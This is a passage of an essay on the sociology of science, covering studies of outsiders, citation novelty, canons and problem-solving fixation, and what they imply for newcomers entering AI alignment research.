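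Few of the stars could have blocked rivals' grants or papers directly, so such blocking can't account for the result. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three had edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. The rise in outsiders' papers was largely confined to subfields whose star had been especially eminent, whether the researchers measured eminence by citations, publications, funding or the star's share of the subfield's papers. If so, deference to a star could keep outsiders away even if the star does nothing to discourage them.

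But nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away, and competition could produce the same pattern. A brilliant scientist with a large laboratory may solve the best problems first, so a sensible outsider would work where there is less competition. When the scientist dies, those problems become available to others. Outsiders could stay away for this reason without deferring to the star's opinions. The distinction matters for a young field because encouraging newcomers to think independently would reduce deference but wouldn't slow down a fast competitor.

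After an eminent star died, fewer outsiders entered subfields where articles were close in subject, cited one another heavily, or were often written by the same groups of coauthors. Fewer also entered where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, often wrote editorials (a sign that they were journal editors) or held a large share of the subfield's grants. Many of these differences weren't statistically significant, though they all pointed in the same direction. They are also only correlations, because tight-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways.

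The first two of these features somewhat resemble a canon. A subfield whose members agree on the questions and mainly cite one another may look forbidding to outsiders, or may have fewer openings for their methods. Either would affect whether outsiders enter at all. Someone who would have to learn forty tightly connected papers might decide not to bother, which is a drawback of having a canon even if reading it doesn't harm anyone's thinking.

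### How both results can be true

Outsiders can produce most of a field's successful papers even if each of their papers is less likely to succeed than an insider's. Suppose outsiders write 1,000 papers in a field and 2.2 per cent are hits, the rate for the largest pivots, while insiders write 100 papers and 7.4 per cent are hits. Outsiders then have 22 hits and insiders about seven. Someone who looked only at the hits would see that three-quarters came from outsiders, but would miss that an insider's paper was more than three times as likely to be a hit.

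Entrants in this example produce more hits than insiders once they write more than about 3.4 papers for each insider paper. But a reader must go through about 45 entrant papers to find one hit, compared with about 14 insider papers. In a field where a few senior people do most of the sorting, that could be more reading than they have time for.

But base rates alone can't reconcile the two studies. About half the articles in the stars' subfields had authors who had never published there, so entrants didn't outnumber insiders by anything close to ten to one. With equal numbers of papers and the same two rates, entrants would have produced only 23 per cent of the hits. Hits also rose by a larger percentage than papers did, the opposite of what we would expect if the newcomers had simply been numerous and weak.

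The two studies also made different comparisons. Hill and colleagues compared work far from a researcher's earlier research with work close to it. Azoulay and colleagues compared non-collaborators' papers in subfields that had lost a star with non-collaborators' papers in subfields that hadn't. They never tested whether outsiders did better than insiders. To take an invented example, suppose non-collaborators would have written 1,000 papers with 50 hits, but after the deaths they write 1,086 papers with 65 hits. The 86 extra papers brought 15 extra hits, a hit rate of about 17 per cent, but the rate for all 1,086 papers is 6 per cent, and the star's collaborators could still have a higher one.

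How far researchers move probably explains more of the apparent conflict. A geneticist who had studied spores in another fungus would be an outsider to Herskowitz's 72 articles, but would still cite mostly the same genetics journals, so their pivot would be small by Hill's measure. Many of the successful outsiders in the star study may have moved only a short way, like the typical InnoCentive winner, who worked inside their own field but near its edge. The outsiders also chose when to enter and presumably had something to contribute, whereas researchers who abandon a retracted result may have no good idea where to go next.

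If this is right, the most promising outsider is someone from a neighbouring area with a specific idea. Neither team tested this directly, because nobody has measured how far the people who entered the dead scientists' subfields had moved from their earlier work. The publication records needed to measure this exist.

### A field with a few prominent founders

Parts of alignment look like the subfields where a star's death made the most difference. Three authors together wrote up to 35 per cent of the articles in the alignment foundations cluster, and the star's share of a subfield's papers was one of the measures of eminence that predicted entry by newcomers after the star died. But the evidence on star deaths all comes from the life sciences, where people depend on laboratories and large grants, so it doesn't show that alignment's founders are keeping good outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues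 warn against applying it to other fields, and suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. Alignment may be one of these, since anyone with a laptop can post an argument on LessWrong.

They also point out that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is new. Shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work, and without them each newcomer may start from the beginning. The biomedical subfields in the study had settled theory behind them, which conceptual alignment research lacks. Its founders might therefore be providing a structure the field needs, or imposing one too early.

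Any effect founders have on entry is separate from the effect of reading their work. The star study is about who joins a subfield and publishes in it. A person can read every essay a founder has written and still disagree in public, as Turner did. Someone may also avoid a topic because a famous person works on it, without having read any of that person's essays. If deference is keeping people out, the obvious remedies concern money and attention, since telling newcomers to read less would not change who controls the grants. Funders could ask reviewers from outside a founder's circle to judge proposals, or have proposals judged without names attached.

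The pivot penalty is also hard to apply directly to alignment research. Publication databases count each year's proceedings of a computing conference as a separate journal, so a researcher can seem to pivot by citing this year's volume of the same conference. Hill and colleagues think this is why distributed computing, computer hardware and one other small area of computing were among the ten fields out of 153 where large pivots weren't associated with fewer hits. The larger computing fields do show the penalty, but the measure may be less reliable in machine learning, where conferences matter a great deal. The database also leaves out forum posts.

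If the penalty does apply to alignment, it affects the newcomer and the field differently. A crystallographer who moves gives up the hit papers they would probably have had in crystallography, but those papers would have done nothing for alignment. The field gains if their alignment work is worth the money and readers' time it uses. A funder could therefore be right to encourage a move that lowers someone's expected citations, but should tell them about the risk.

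Newcomers who want to limit that risk could start with a problem near what they already know. A statistician could begin with how to tell whether a difference between two model evaluations is real, and would probably need only a small part of the alignment literature to do it well. Starting with theories of idealised agents would take the statistician much further from their own field. The main measure looks back only three years, so a statistician who published only on alignment for three years would then count as an insider.

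We would learn more about alignment from two inexpensive studies than from either of these large ones. One would count the newcomers who post on a topic before and after a researcher who dominated it stops writing about it, and compare the change with similar topics whose leading author stayed. Leading authors probably tend to leave topics with little left to discover, which would also attract fewer newcomers. A rise in newcomers after a departure would therefore be fairly good evidence that the leading author's presence had kept them out.

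The other study would compare outsiders who seem to have read the field's literature with outsiders who seem not to have, which neither the pivot study nor the star study does. An investigator could collect papers by people who recently came from another field and separate those that cite the central works on their problem from those that don't. Experts who can't see the references would then rate both groups for originality and for known mistakes. The comparison would still be imperfect, because careful people may be more likely both to read and to do good work.

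## Papers that combine familiar and distant sources

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined the references of 17.9 million papers as a record of the knowledge they drew on. Papers that relied mainly on familiar pairings of sources and added a few unfamiliar ones were the most likely to be highly cited.

### Scoring references against chance

To identify atypical combinations, Uzzi and colleagues needed to know how often chance alone would pair two sources, so they randomly swapped the citation links between papers. Every paper kept its number of references, and every cited paper kept its number of citations. They then took each pair of journals and compared how often authors really cited the two together with how often it happened in the shuffled versions:

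z = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose authors cited two journals together 130 times in a year, while the shuffled versions averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Then z is 3, and the pair is conventional. If authors had cited them together only 80 times, z would be −2 and the pair would be atypical. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

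Five references make ten pairs, so every paper has a whole set of scores. Imagine a paper with four references to chemistry journals and one to an ecology journal, and with these scores:

−8, −3, 2, 5, 20, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90

The four lowest scores belong to the pairs that include the ecology journal. The median is 25, so the paper's typical pair is conventional. Uzzi and colleagues also looked at the 10th percentile, the score below which the lowest tenth of a paper's pairs fall. Here it is below zero, so the paper counts as having an atypical "tail". A hit is a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations after eight years. The table shows hits per 100 papers published between 1990 and 2000.

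| Typical pair | Atypical tail | No atypical tail |
|---|---|---|
| In the more conventional half of papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| In the less conventional half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Only 6.7 per cent of papers were in the most successful group, but they produced about one in eight of all hits. Papers that used only conventional pairs still had a hit rate slightly above the average of 5 per cent, so citation counts show no disadvantage to this approach.

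The name "less conventional half" is also misleading, because science is very conventional by this measure. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median score above 99.5, and fewer than 3 per cent had a median below zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about papers whose pairs are mostly atypical.

About 50 per cent of papers with three or more authors had an atypical tail, compared with 36 per cent of single-author papers, and the typical pairs in the team papers were just as conventional. This gives some support for pairing outsiders with insiders, as several alignment programmes have done. However, larger teams also have more people suggesting references, which might explain the difference.

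### What else the score picks up

One criticism is that a score like this measures interdisciplinarity rather than novelty. The two overlap, but only 40.1 per cent of journal pairs from different disciplines scored below zero in the 1990s. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which overlaps with materials science and so with chemistry and engineering. Combining these fields is interdisciplinary but no longer novel.

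Interdisciplinary work doesn't reliably have more impact either. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (2015) mentions an earlier comparison of Dutch physics programmes, in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of the subject, although the gap narrowed with measures that allow for differences between fields. But *International Research Collaboration* (2018) describes an analysis of 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers in which those that cited the rarest pairs of journals received the most citations. The rarity of the combination seems to matter more than whether a paper is interdisciplinary.

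The criticism that the score reflects citation habits is harder to dismiss. A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs. If two of the references come from a distant field, 57 of those pairs, or 13 per cent, include at least one of the two. If all 57 are rare, that is enough to give the paper an atypical tail. An author could therefore improve a finished paper's classification by adding two such references, without changing the idea.

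The score also depends on the size of the journals. In the example above, a pair that authors cited together 30 per cent more often than chance had a z of 3. If the journals were big enough for the shuffled average to be 10,000, the standard deviation would be roughly 100, and the same 30 per cent excess would give a z of 30. Papers that cite large, busy journals will therefore look more conventional, and papers in busy areas also have more potential readers to cite them. Uzzi and colleagues compared papers within the same field in part of their analysis, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

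Authors sometimes also present new ideas in old terms. Uzzi and colleagues recall that Newton used accepted geometry to present his laws of gravitation, although his new calculus had been important in reaching them. If many authors do this, conventional references may partly reflect what they thought readers would accept. An alignment newcomer could have an idea first and read the canon afterwards to explain it, and the published paper would look the same as if they had read the canon first.

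### Mixed teams and outsiders with a distant audience

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, tried to measure surprise more directly. They built a model that predicts which combinations will appear in next year's papers, and counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. The model treats a paper's keywords (its "contents") separately from the journals it cites (its "contexts"). They applied it to about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents.

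In the model, each journal belongs partly to several fields, with shares that add up to 1. Suppose there are two fields, and journal A belongs 90 per cent to the first and 10 per cent to the second, while journal B is the other way round. The model multiplies the two journals' shares within each field and adds the results. Two journals like A get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while A and B get 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model then multiplies this sum by the popularity of each journal, so a pairing is most surprising when the journals belong mostly to different fields and are seldom cited.

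Shi and Evans defined hits as the top 10 per cent of papers. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents about twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were very surprising in both ways were hits. The two kinds of surprise were almost unrelated. A 1997 paper on software for searching protein and DNA databases ranked in the 97th percentile for how surprising its contexts were but only the 15th for its contents, and became one of the 15 most cited papers ever.

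Experts' opinions are some evidence that the scores capture more than citation habits. On a website where established biologists recommend papers, the biologists tended to label papers with surprising contents as new findings or new drug targets. They more often labelled papers with surprising contexts as controversial, interesting hypotheses or technical advances.

Shi and Evans then asked who writes surprising papers. An author may have had an unusual career, a team may bring together people from different fields, or researchers may publish for an audience far from their own field, which Shi and Evans call an expedition. They measure the length of an expedition by the average distance between the journals where the authors have published and the journal where the new paper appears. For a paper in journal A, the example above gives these distances:

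| Authors' earlier publications | Distance from journal A |
|---|---|
| Only in journals like A | 0.18 |
| Half in journals like A, half in journals like B | 0.50 |
| Only in journals like B | 0.82 |

In biomedicine, papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The hit rate also rose as careers and teams became more unusual, but more slowly. Papers from long expeditions did well even when their authors had ordinary careers and teams. The pattern was stronger in physics but disappeared in patents, where inventors cite distant technologies as readily as near ones.

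A mixed team scores lower than a team of outsiders partly because some of its members are already close to the audience, so the result doesn't show that an outsider would do worse with an insider as co-author.

These findings may be compatible with the pivot penalty despite the apparent contradiction, because Hill and colleagues measured changes in what researchers cite. A statistician who publishes in a biology journal and still cites mostly statistics makes a small pivot but a long expedition. Both results would make sense if outsiders did best when they took methods they already knew to people who lacked them, and worst when they left those methods behind. This explanation is plausible, but it combines two separate studies, and testing it directly would require both measures for the same papers.

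General journals such as *Science* are one reason for caution about the expedition result. If there are four fields and a general journal belongs equally to each, the formula gives it a distance of 0.75 from every journal, including itself. Someone who had published only in that journal would therefore appear to be on a long expedition each time. Articles in prestigious general journals get many citations anyway, and the main comparison doesn't adjust for the journal.

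The other is a selection effect that Shi and Evans acknowledge, since they could study only papers that had passed peer review. For example, 100 ordinary manuscripts and 100 surprising ones might each include ten future hits. If reviewers accept 50 of the ordinary manuscripts and only 20 of the surprising ones, including all the hits, the published hit rates are 20 per cent and 50 per cent, although both groups started at 10 per cent. An outsider deciding whether to try an expedition needs to know the hit rate among all attempts, which is lower than the published rate.

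### Reviewers and early citations

In "Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier" (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at a university and assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. An alignment expert may therefore mark down an outsider's proposal for being novel or an insider's conventional proposal for being easy to criticise.

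The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. Reviewers might be wrong to give novel proposals low scores, or they might be fairly estimating the risk that an untried idea will fail. The experiment can't show which is true because it recorded only reviewers' opinions of the proposals, not how the research turned out.

Citations give partial evidence on whether combining familiar and distant sources helps. In "Bias Against Novelty in Science" (2016), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan looked for papers that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more, and many of their extra citations came from other fields. Shi and Evans cite this paper as evidence of a bias against novelty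 in funding and publication, and argue that novel papers tend to have more impact once published.

In alignment, early judgments of an outsider's work are therefore likely to be too low on average, whether they are based on reviews or on the first two years of citations. Most poorly received ideas still fail, though, and higher variance means more failures as well as more successes.

### How a large field settles on its canon

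How much attention a novel paper gets also depends on the size of its field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. Its "canon" is a field's most cited papers, which is narrower than the alignment canon.

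| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1 per cent | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that are more disruptive than not | 49% | 13% |

These figures are estimates from lines fitted to all the subjects. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received the same number of citations from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent lost about 17 per cent. New papers were less likely to reach the top, and those that did got there almost at once instead of gaining readers gradually.

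Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is overload. Reviewers and readers with too many papers to consider make sense of a new one by relating it to work they already know. Researchers respond by tying their papers to famous ones and avoiding ideas that would be hard to connect to familiar work. Each new paper then adds citations to the papers that are already cited most.

They explain the second mechanism with a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly enough for the sand to settle between them, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the grains fall quickly, many small slides interrupt one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a promising idea needs time to pass from reader to reader, and in a crowded field other new ideas draw those readers away first.

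The data fit this account, but they would also fit others. In their paper's supplement, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that young fields explore until they find a fruitful canon, which then helps them grow. In that case, a settled canon would be a sign of success. Field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out this alternative.

Citation habits can also distort the disruption figures. The measure counts a paper as disruptive when most of the later papers that cite it don't also cite its references. If authors in crowded fields routinely add famous references, a paper and those that cite it will share more references, and the measure will fall even if the ideas are as new as before.

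Chu and Evans found that how much researchers cited canonical papers depended much more on the size of the field when they were writing than on its size when they entered it. Even veterans cited canonical papers more when many others were publishing. If the canon became fixed because newcomers absorbed it during training, the field's size at entry should have mattered most. The result suggests that crowding does more than early reading to concentrate a field's citations, although citing a famous paper isn't the same as thinking in its terms.

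By this standard, alignment was a small field in 2022, with a little over 400 articles a year in Kirchner and colleagues' count. Fields of that size still replace their most cited papers fairly quickly, so the theory gives no reason to expect the canon to have stopped changing by then, but growth since will have raised the risk. Empirical alignment papers also compete for readers with the rest of machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest categories in the Web of Science. An outsider with a new method may get noticed more easily on a narrow conceptual problem, where a few dozen people read most new work, than at a large machine learning conference.

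### AI tools and the range of topics

AI tools might relieve overload by helping researchers search further afield. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and found 310,957 of them. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

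Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the width of the region each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63 per cent narrower than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines. They also found that AI papers were concentrated where data were plentiful, and that a topic's original popularity and funding made little difference.

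Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suspect that this leads to duplication, because authors who don't know of one another may be doing similar work. As evidence, they report that the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much more alike than the closest pairs that did. But the sample had about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pairs in a larger sample tend to be more alike anyway.

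The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has become that much narrower. The team also can't be sure that using AI caused the difference, since people who already worked on data-rich topics had more reason to adopt it.

The study excludes computer science, and most of its AI papers used methods such as image classifiers to analyse data, which is different from asking a chatbot to summarise the alignment literature. The closest parallel in alignment is probably that researchers are drawn to topics with convenient material. AI tools make it quicker to produce another paper on a topic that has open models and a ready-made benchmark, while a question such as what an agent's goals consist of has no dataset to start from. Newcomers who choose topics by how much the tools can help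 may crowd into those with models and benchmarks, even if they haven't read any of the canon.

### Whose conventions to learn

Together, the citation studies suggest that it helps to know one field's conventions well and also know something foreign to it. They don't show which field should supply the conventions. A statistician writing about detecting sabotage by a model could cite mostly statistics and a little alignment work, or the reverse. The score that Uzzi and colleagues used could place both papers in the most successful group, though the first would require reading much less of the alignment canon.

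Shi and Evans's study gives some reason to learn the audience's conventions too. The outsiders in it had published in the distant field's journals, so they had presumably persuaded its reviewers that the problem mattered and the solution was new. An outsider can do this by reading closely on one problem. Someone who knows only the alignment canon would probably gain more from studying economics or biology for a few months than from reading the last hundred forum posts on a familiar topic. Novices know neither the canon nor another field, and nothing in these studies suggests that this helps them.

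Citation data could also show how inward-looking alignment research is. The collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled would be a good place to start, because it includes forum posts. An investigator could measure what share of the links in alignment texts lead to other alignment texts, then shuffle the links to estimate the share expected by chance. If the real share was 60 per cent and the chance share was 10 per cent, alignment authors would be citing one another six times as often as expected. To interpret that ratio, the investigator would need to compare it with the ratios for other young fields, because researchers in every field favour work from their own field.

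A high ratio could also have a harmless cause, since people who take care to avoid duplication cite their predecessors. It would be more useful to have experts rate alignment texts blind, as in the suggested comparison of outsiders' papers, but to group the texts by whether they combine the usual sources with a few distant ones. If the pattern from the sciences holds in alignment, texts that combine the two should get the highest ratings, and texts that cite neither the canon nor any other established literature should get the lowest.

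## Experiments that show people earlier solutions before they work

A list of references shows what an author cited, but not what the author had read before having the idea. Psychologists can control what people see beforehand by showing an earlier solution to one group, withholding it from another, and giving both groups the same problem. These experiments are therefore the closest available evidence on whether reading the alignment canon hampers new ideas. However, most last under an hour, and the earlier solution is usually a rule, a sketch or a chess move.

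### The water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars of known size. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give the example of jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. If the jars are A, B and C, the solver fills B, pours from it once into A and twice into C, and has the right amount left:

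B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

The same rule solved all five introductory problems. Participants then got problems such as one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The rule still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but filling A and pouring off C once is much quicker (23 − 3 = 20). Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80 per cent of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method.

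Those people still got the right answer, but the habit did more damage on the next problem, which only the short method could solve. The jars held 28, 76 and 3, and the target was 25. The old rule gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Of the people who had practised the rule, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of those who had skipped the introductory problems. Many of those who failed said the problem had no solution.

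A few minutes of practice stopped most people from finding a solution that needed only one subtraction. But the rule had worked all five times Luchins's participants had used it, whereas readers of the alignment canon mostly read about proposals that somebody else says won't work. The experiment is a better model of an empirical researcher who reuses a technique after several successes with it.

Familiarity can have a similar effect without practice. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014), people looked for a five-letter word among six letters, three of them grouped in the middle. They did worse when those three spelled a word than when the experimenters had scrambled them.

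### Chess players who know a good move

Chess lets researchers test people who have built up their knowledge over years. Several experiments use the "smothered mate", a well-known finish in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Bilalić and colleagues describe how Saariluoma gave 12 players four problems with this solution, then a position that allowed both a smothered mate and two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 missed both shorter wins. After practising one of the shorter wins, the players returned to the same position and found that win but still missed the other. An alignment newcomer who reads one critique of a standard framing could similarly become fixated on the critic's framing.

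Saariluoma also checked whether the better solutions were too hard to find. He gave six players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one, and they chose the better one only 11 per cent of the time. Another six players of similar strength got the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the better solution 69 per cent of the time.

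Bilalić and colleagues found that a familiar solution reduced chess experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations (600 rating points) weaker. A player that much weaker would expect to score only about 3 per cent against the stronger one. But the stronger the players were, the less the familiar solution affected them.

*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) used eye movements to explain how this happens. Once expert chess players had a first idea, they looked mainly at the parts of the board that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. If the same is true of reading, alignment researchers who feel they have kept an open mind about the canon may be wrong, and asking them wouldn't show whether they have.

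The effect depends on the familiar move being good. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also used positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. This is encouraging for people who read about failed proposals, if they can see the failure for themselves. A chess player can work out within a few moves that a blunder loses, but a reader of a forum debate may have to take one side's word that a proposal fails.

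### Baseball fans and word puzzles

In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) argued from three experiments that knowledge of a subject can cause fixation even when nobody has just shown the person a solution. Her earlier paper, *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (1997), describes two experiments of this kind in detail. Participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that made a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

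Wiley designed some of the puzzles to mislead people who knew about baseball. The words "plate" and "broken" suggest "home" to a baseball fan, because of home plate and broken home, but the third word is "shot" and the answer is "glass". The first experiment compared 12 students who knew little about baseball with 12 who knew more. Both groups solved half of the neutral puzzles. On the misleading ones, the students who knew little solved 40 per cent and those who knew more solved 15 per cent. Each student had five misleading puzzles, so the groups solved about 24 and nine of them in total.

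The better-informed students weren't experts. They had answered at least 15 of 45 questions about baseball correctly, and the best score was 32. Bilalić and colleagues also object that baseball knowledge is no use in a word puzzle, so the result doesn't show experts failing at what they are expert in. They make the same objection to a study of bridge players, in which the experimenters changed the rules of the game. Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to the deeper changes, but they still played the changed game better. A well-read researcher could likewise suffer from fixation and still do better than someone who has read nothing.

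Wiley mentions an example closer to professional work. Accountants who had just read about a tax law that ruled out certain standard deductions were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. An alignment researcher who knows an old argument well might likewise read a result that undermines it and still rely on the argument.

### What examples do to designers

Jansson and Smith published the founding experiments on design fixation in 1991. They defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts", according to *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022). In one experiment, which Wiley summarises, they asked designers for a spill-proof coffee mug and told them not to use a mouthpiece. Designers who saw a prototype with a mouthpiece were still much more likely to include one.

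Fixation on an example doesn't necessarily make ideas less original. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. Compared with people who saw no examples, those who did had ideas that resembled the examples more and fell into fewer categories, but were also more novel. The more closely people copied the examples, the better their solutions tended to be.

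Seeing an example can make people's ideas less varied but more novel, because it may lead them to search one area more deeply. A designer who has seen no examples might suggest a lid, a wider base, a rubber grip and a heavier bottom for the mug, which are four different kinds of idea that nearly anyone would think of. Another designer, after seeing a mug that hangs in a pivoting frame like a ship's compass, might suggest four different frames, which are all one kind of idea but which few other people would have thought of.

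Sio and colleagues found that novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer and less common examples. A single uncommon example helped most. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, similarly distinguish examples that restrict people's ideas from examples that stimulate them. An introductory alignment course does nearly the opposite of what Sio and colleagues' results favour, since it presents dozens of texts chosen partly because they are well known. But the course is meant to teach the subject, and the design studies didn't measure how well people learn.

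The link between copying and quality probably won't carry over to much of the canon. Copying improves a design only if the example has something good in it, and nobody has a working solution to the shutdown problem, for example.

*Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers another, less worrying explanation for the loss of variety, which is that examples use up some of the available ideas. If a problem has ten obvious solutions and the experimenter shows three of them, someone who doesn't want to repeat those has only seven left. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sio and colleagues found that people's ideas became more like the examples. But where it does apply, the loss is harmless to a field, because the ideas newcomers leave out after reading about them, such as the off switch, are ones the field already has.

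The harm is greater when everyone sees the same examples. If 100 designers each see a different unusual mug, each may stay close to that example, but together they explore 100 areas. If they all see the mug in the pivoting frame, the group produces many variations on one idea. The alignment canon is what everyone in the field is expected to know, so the field could lose variety even if each reader's ideas became more novel.

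Examples from a language model seem to make people's work more alike. In "Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content" (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative on average, but these stories were more similar to one another. Alignment newcomers who ask a model for research directions may face the same trade-off.

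### A programming contest with open and closed entries

The experiments so far used small problems that a person could solve in one sitting. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms, as their experiment. The problem came from Harvard Medical School, which wanted a program to annotate genetic sequences. An automatic test scored each submission for accuracy and speed on 100,000 sequences, so entrants could submit a program, see its score and try again.

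The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by their ratings from earlier contests, then went down the list three people at a time, randomly assigning one to each of three groups. In the closed group, entrants could see everyone's scores but nobody else's code. In the open group, anyone could read every submission as soon as it came in. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second, when they could also read all the code from the first week.

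| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

In the open group, 30 of the 33 entrants looked at other people's submissions, viewing an average of 34 each. The group also reported working less, an average of 10 hours compared with 14 in the closed group, though only 60 per cent of people answered that question.

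In the open group, 14 per cent of people entered, compared with 19 per cent in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani call this difference significant, but a simple comparison of the two rates suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. In the closed group, all the prize money went to the people with the best scores, while in the open group half of it went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Some people may have stayed out because winning paid less, and others because they had seen the existing solutions and doubted they could improve on them. More than 40 people in the open group read other people's code and never submitted anything.

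To measure variety, three experts recorded which of ten techniques each submission used, and the researchers counted each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried 30 per cent fewer approaches, partly because it had fewer entrants. Both groups tried about 0.6 approaches per entrant.

The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence of convergence. Boudreau and Lakhani squared each approach's share of the submissions and added up the results, which gives a higher number when a few approaches dominate. The total was 0.099 in the closed group, equivalent to about ten equally popular approaches, and 0.149 in the open group, equivalent to about seven. The open group also avoided bad approaches. Every submission in that group used an approach that ranked in the top half by the best score anyone had achieved with it.

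The open group's top programs scored far higher than the closed group's, but its median entrant did no better. Reading other people's code seems to have helped a few strong entrants improve on one another's work, while most entrants gained little.

The mixed group is the most interesting for alignment because its members worked on the problem for a week before they could read anyone else's attempt, which resembles the advice to attempt a problem, read, and then attempt it again. This group had nearly as many entrants and nearly as much variety as the closed group. Its best score was between those of the other two groups, and its median score was the highest of the three.

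This is limited evidence because Boudreau and Lakhani ran each set of rules only once. One exceptional programmer can decide a group's best score, and once that programmer's code is visible, the others can copy it. The researchers included the mixed group only as a check on the other two. They also warn that the open group's higher performance isn't a general finding, and that early sharing on other problems could lead everyone to settle on a poor approach.

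That risk depends on how well people can tell good solutions from bad ones. The TopCoder entrants could use an automatic score to decide which code was worth copying. Some empirical alignment research comes close to this, for example when teams compare methods for detecting hidden sabotage on the same test cases. Conceptual researchers have only one another's opinions to judge by, so they might converge just as quickly on whichever argument has the most admired author.

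### Warnings, breaks and more expertise

If reading does cause fixation, the simplest way to reduce it would be to warn newcomers, but general instructions to look for something better seem to be weak. Some designers in the mug experiment used a mouthpiece even though they had been told not to. The chess players knew that they should find the fastest checkmate, as Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* points out, but they missed it until the experimenters moved a bishop and made the smothered mate impossible. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. This helped some of them, but many still used the long method.

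The chess blunders suggest that a specific reason for rejecting a solution works better. Whoever compiles a reading list could therefore put each proposal next to the objection that defeated it or, better still, ask readers to find the objection first. Benson-Tilsen already recommends an exercise of this kind. A mentor could also do the equivalent of moving the bishop, by telling a newcomer to assume that the standard approach is impossible and look for another.

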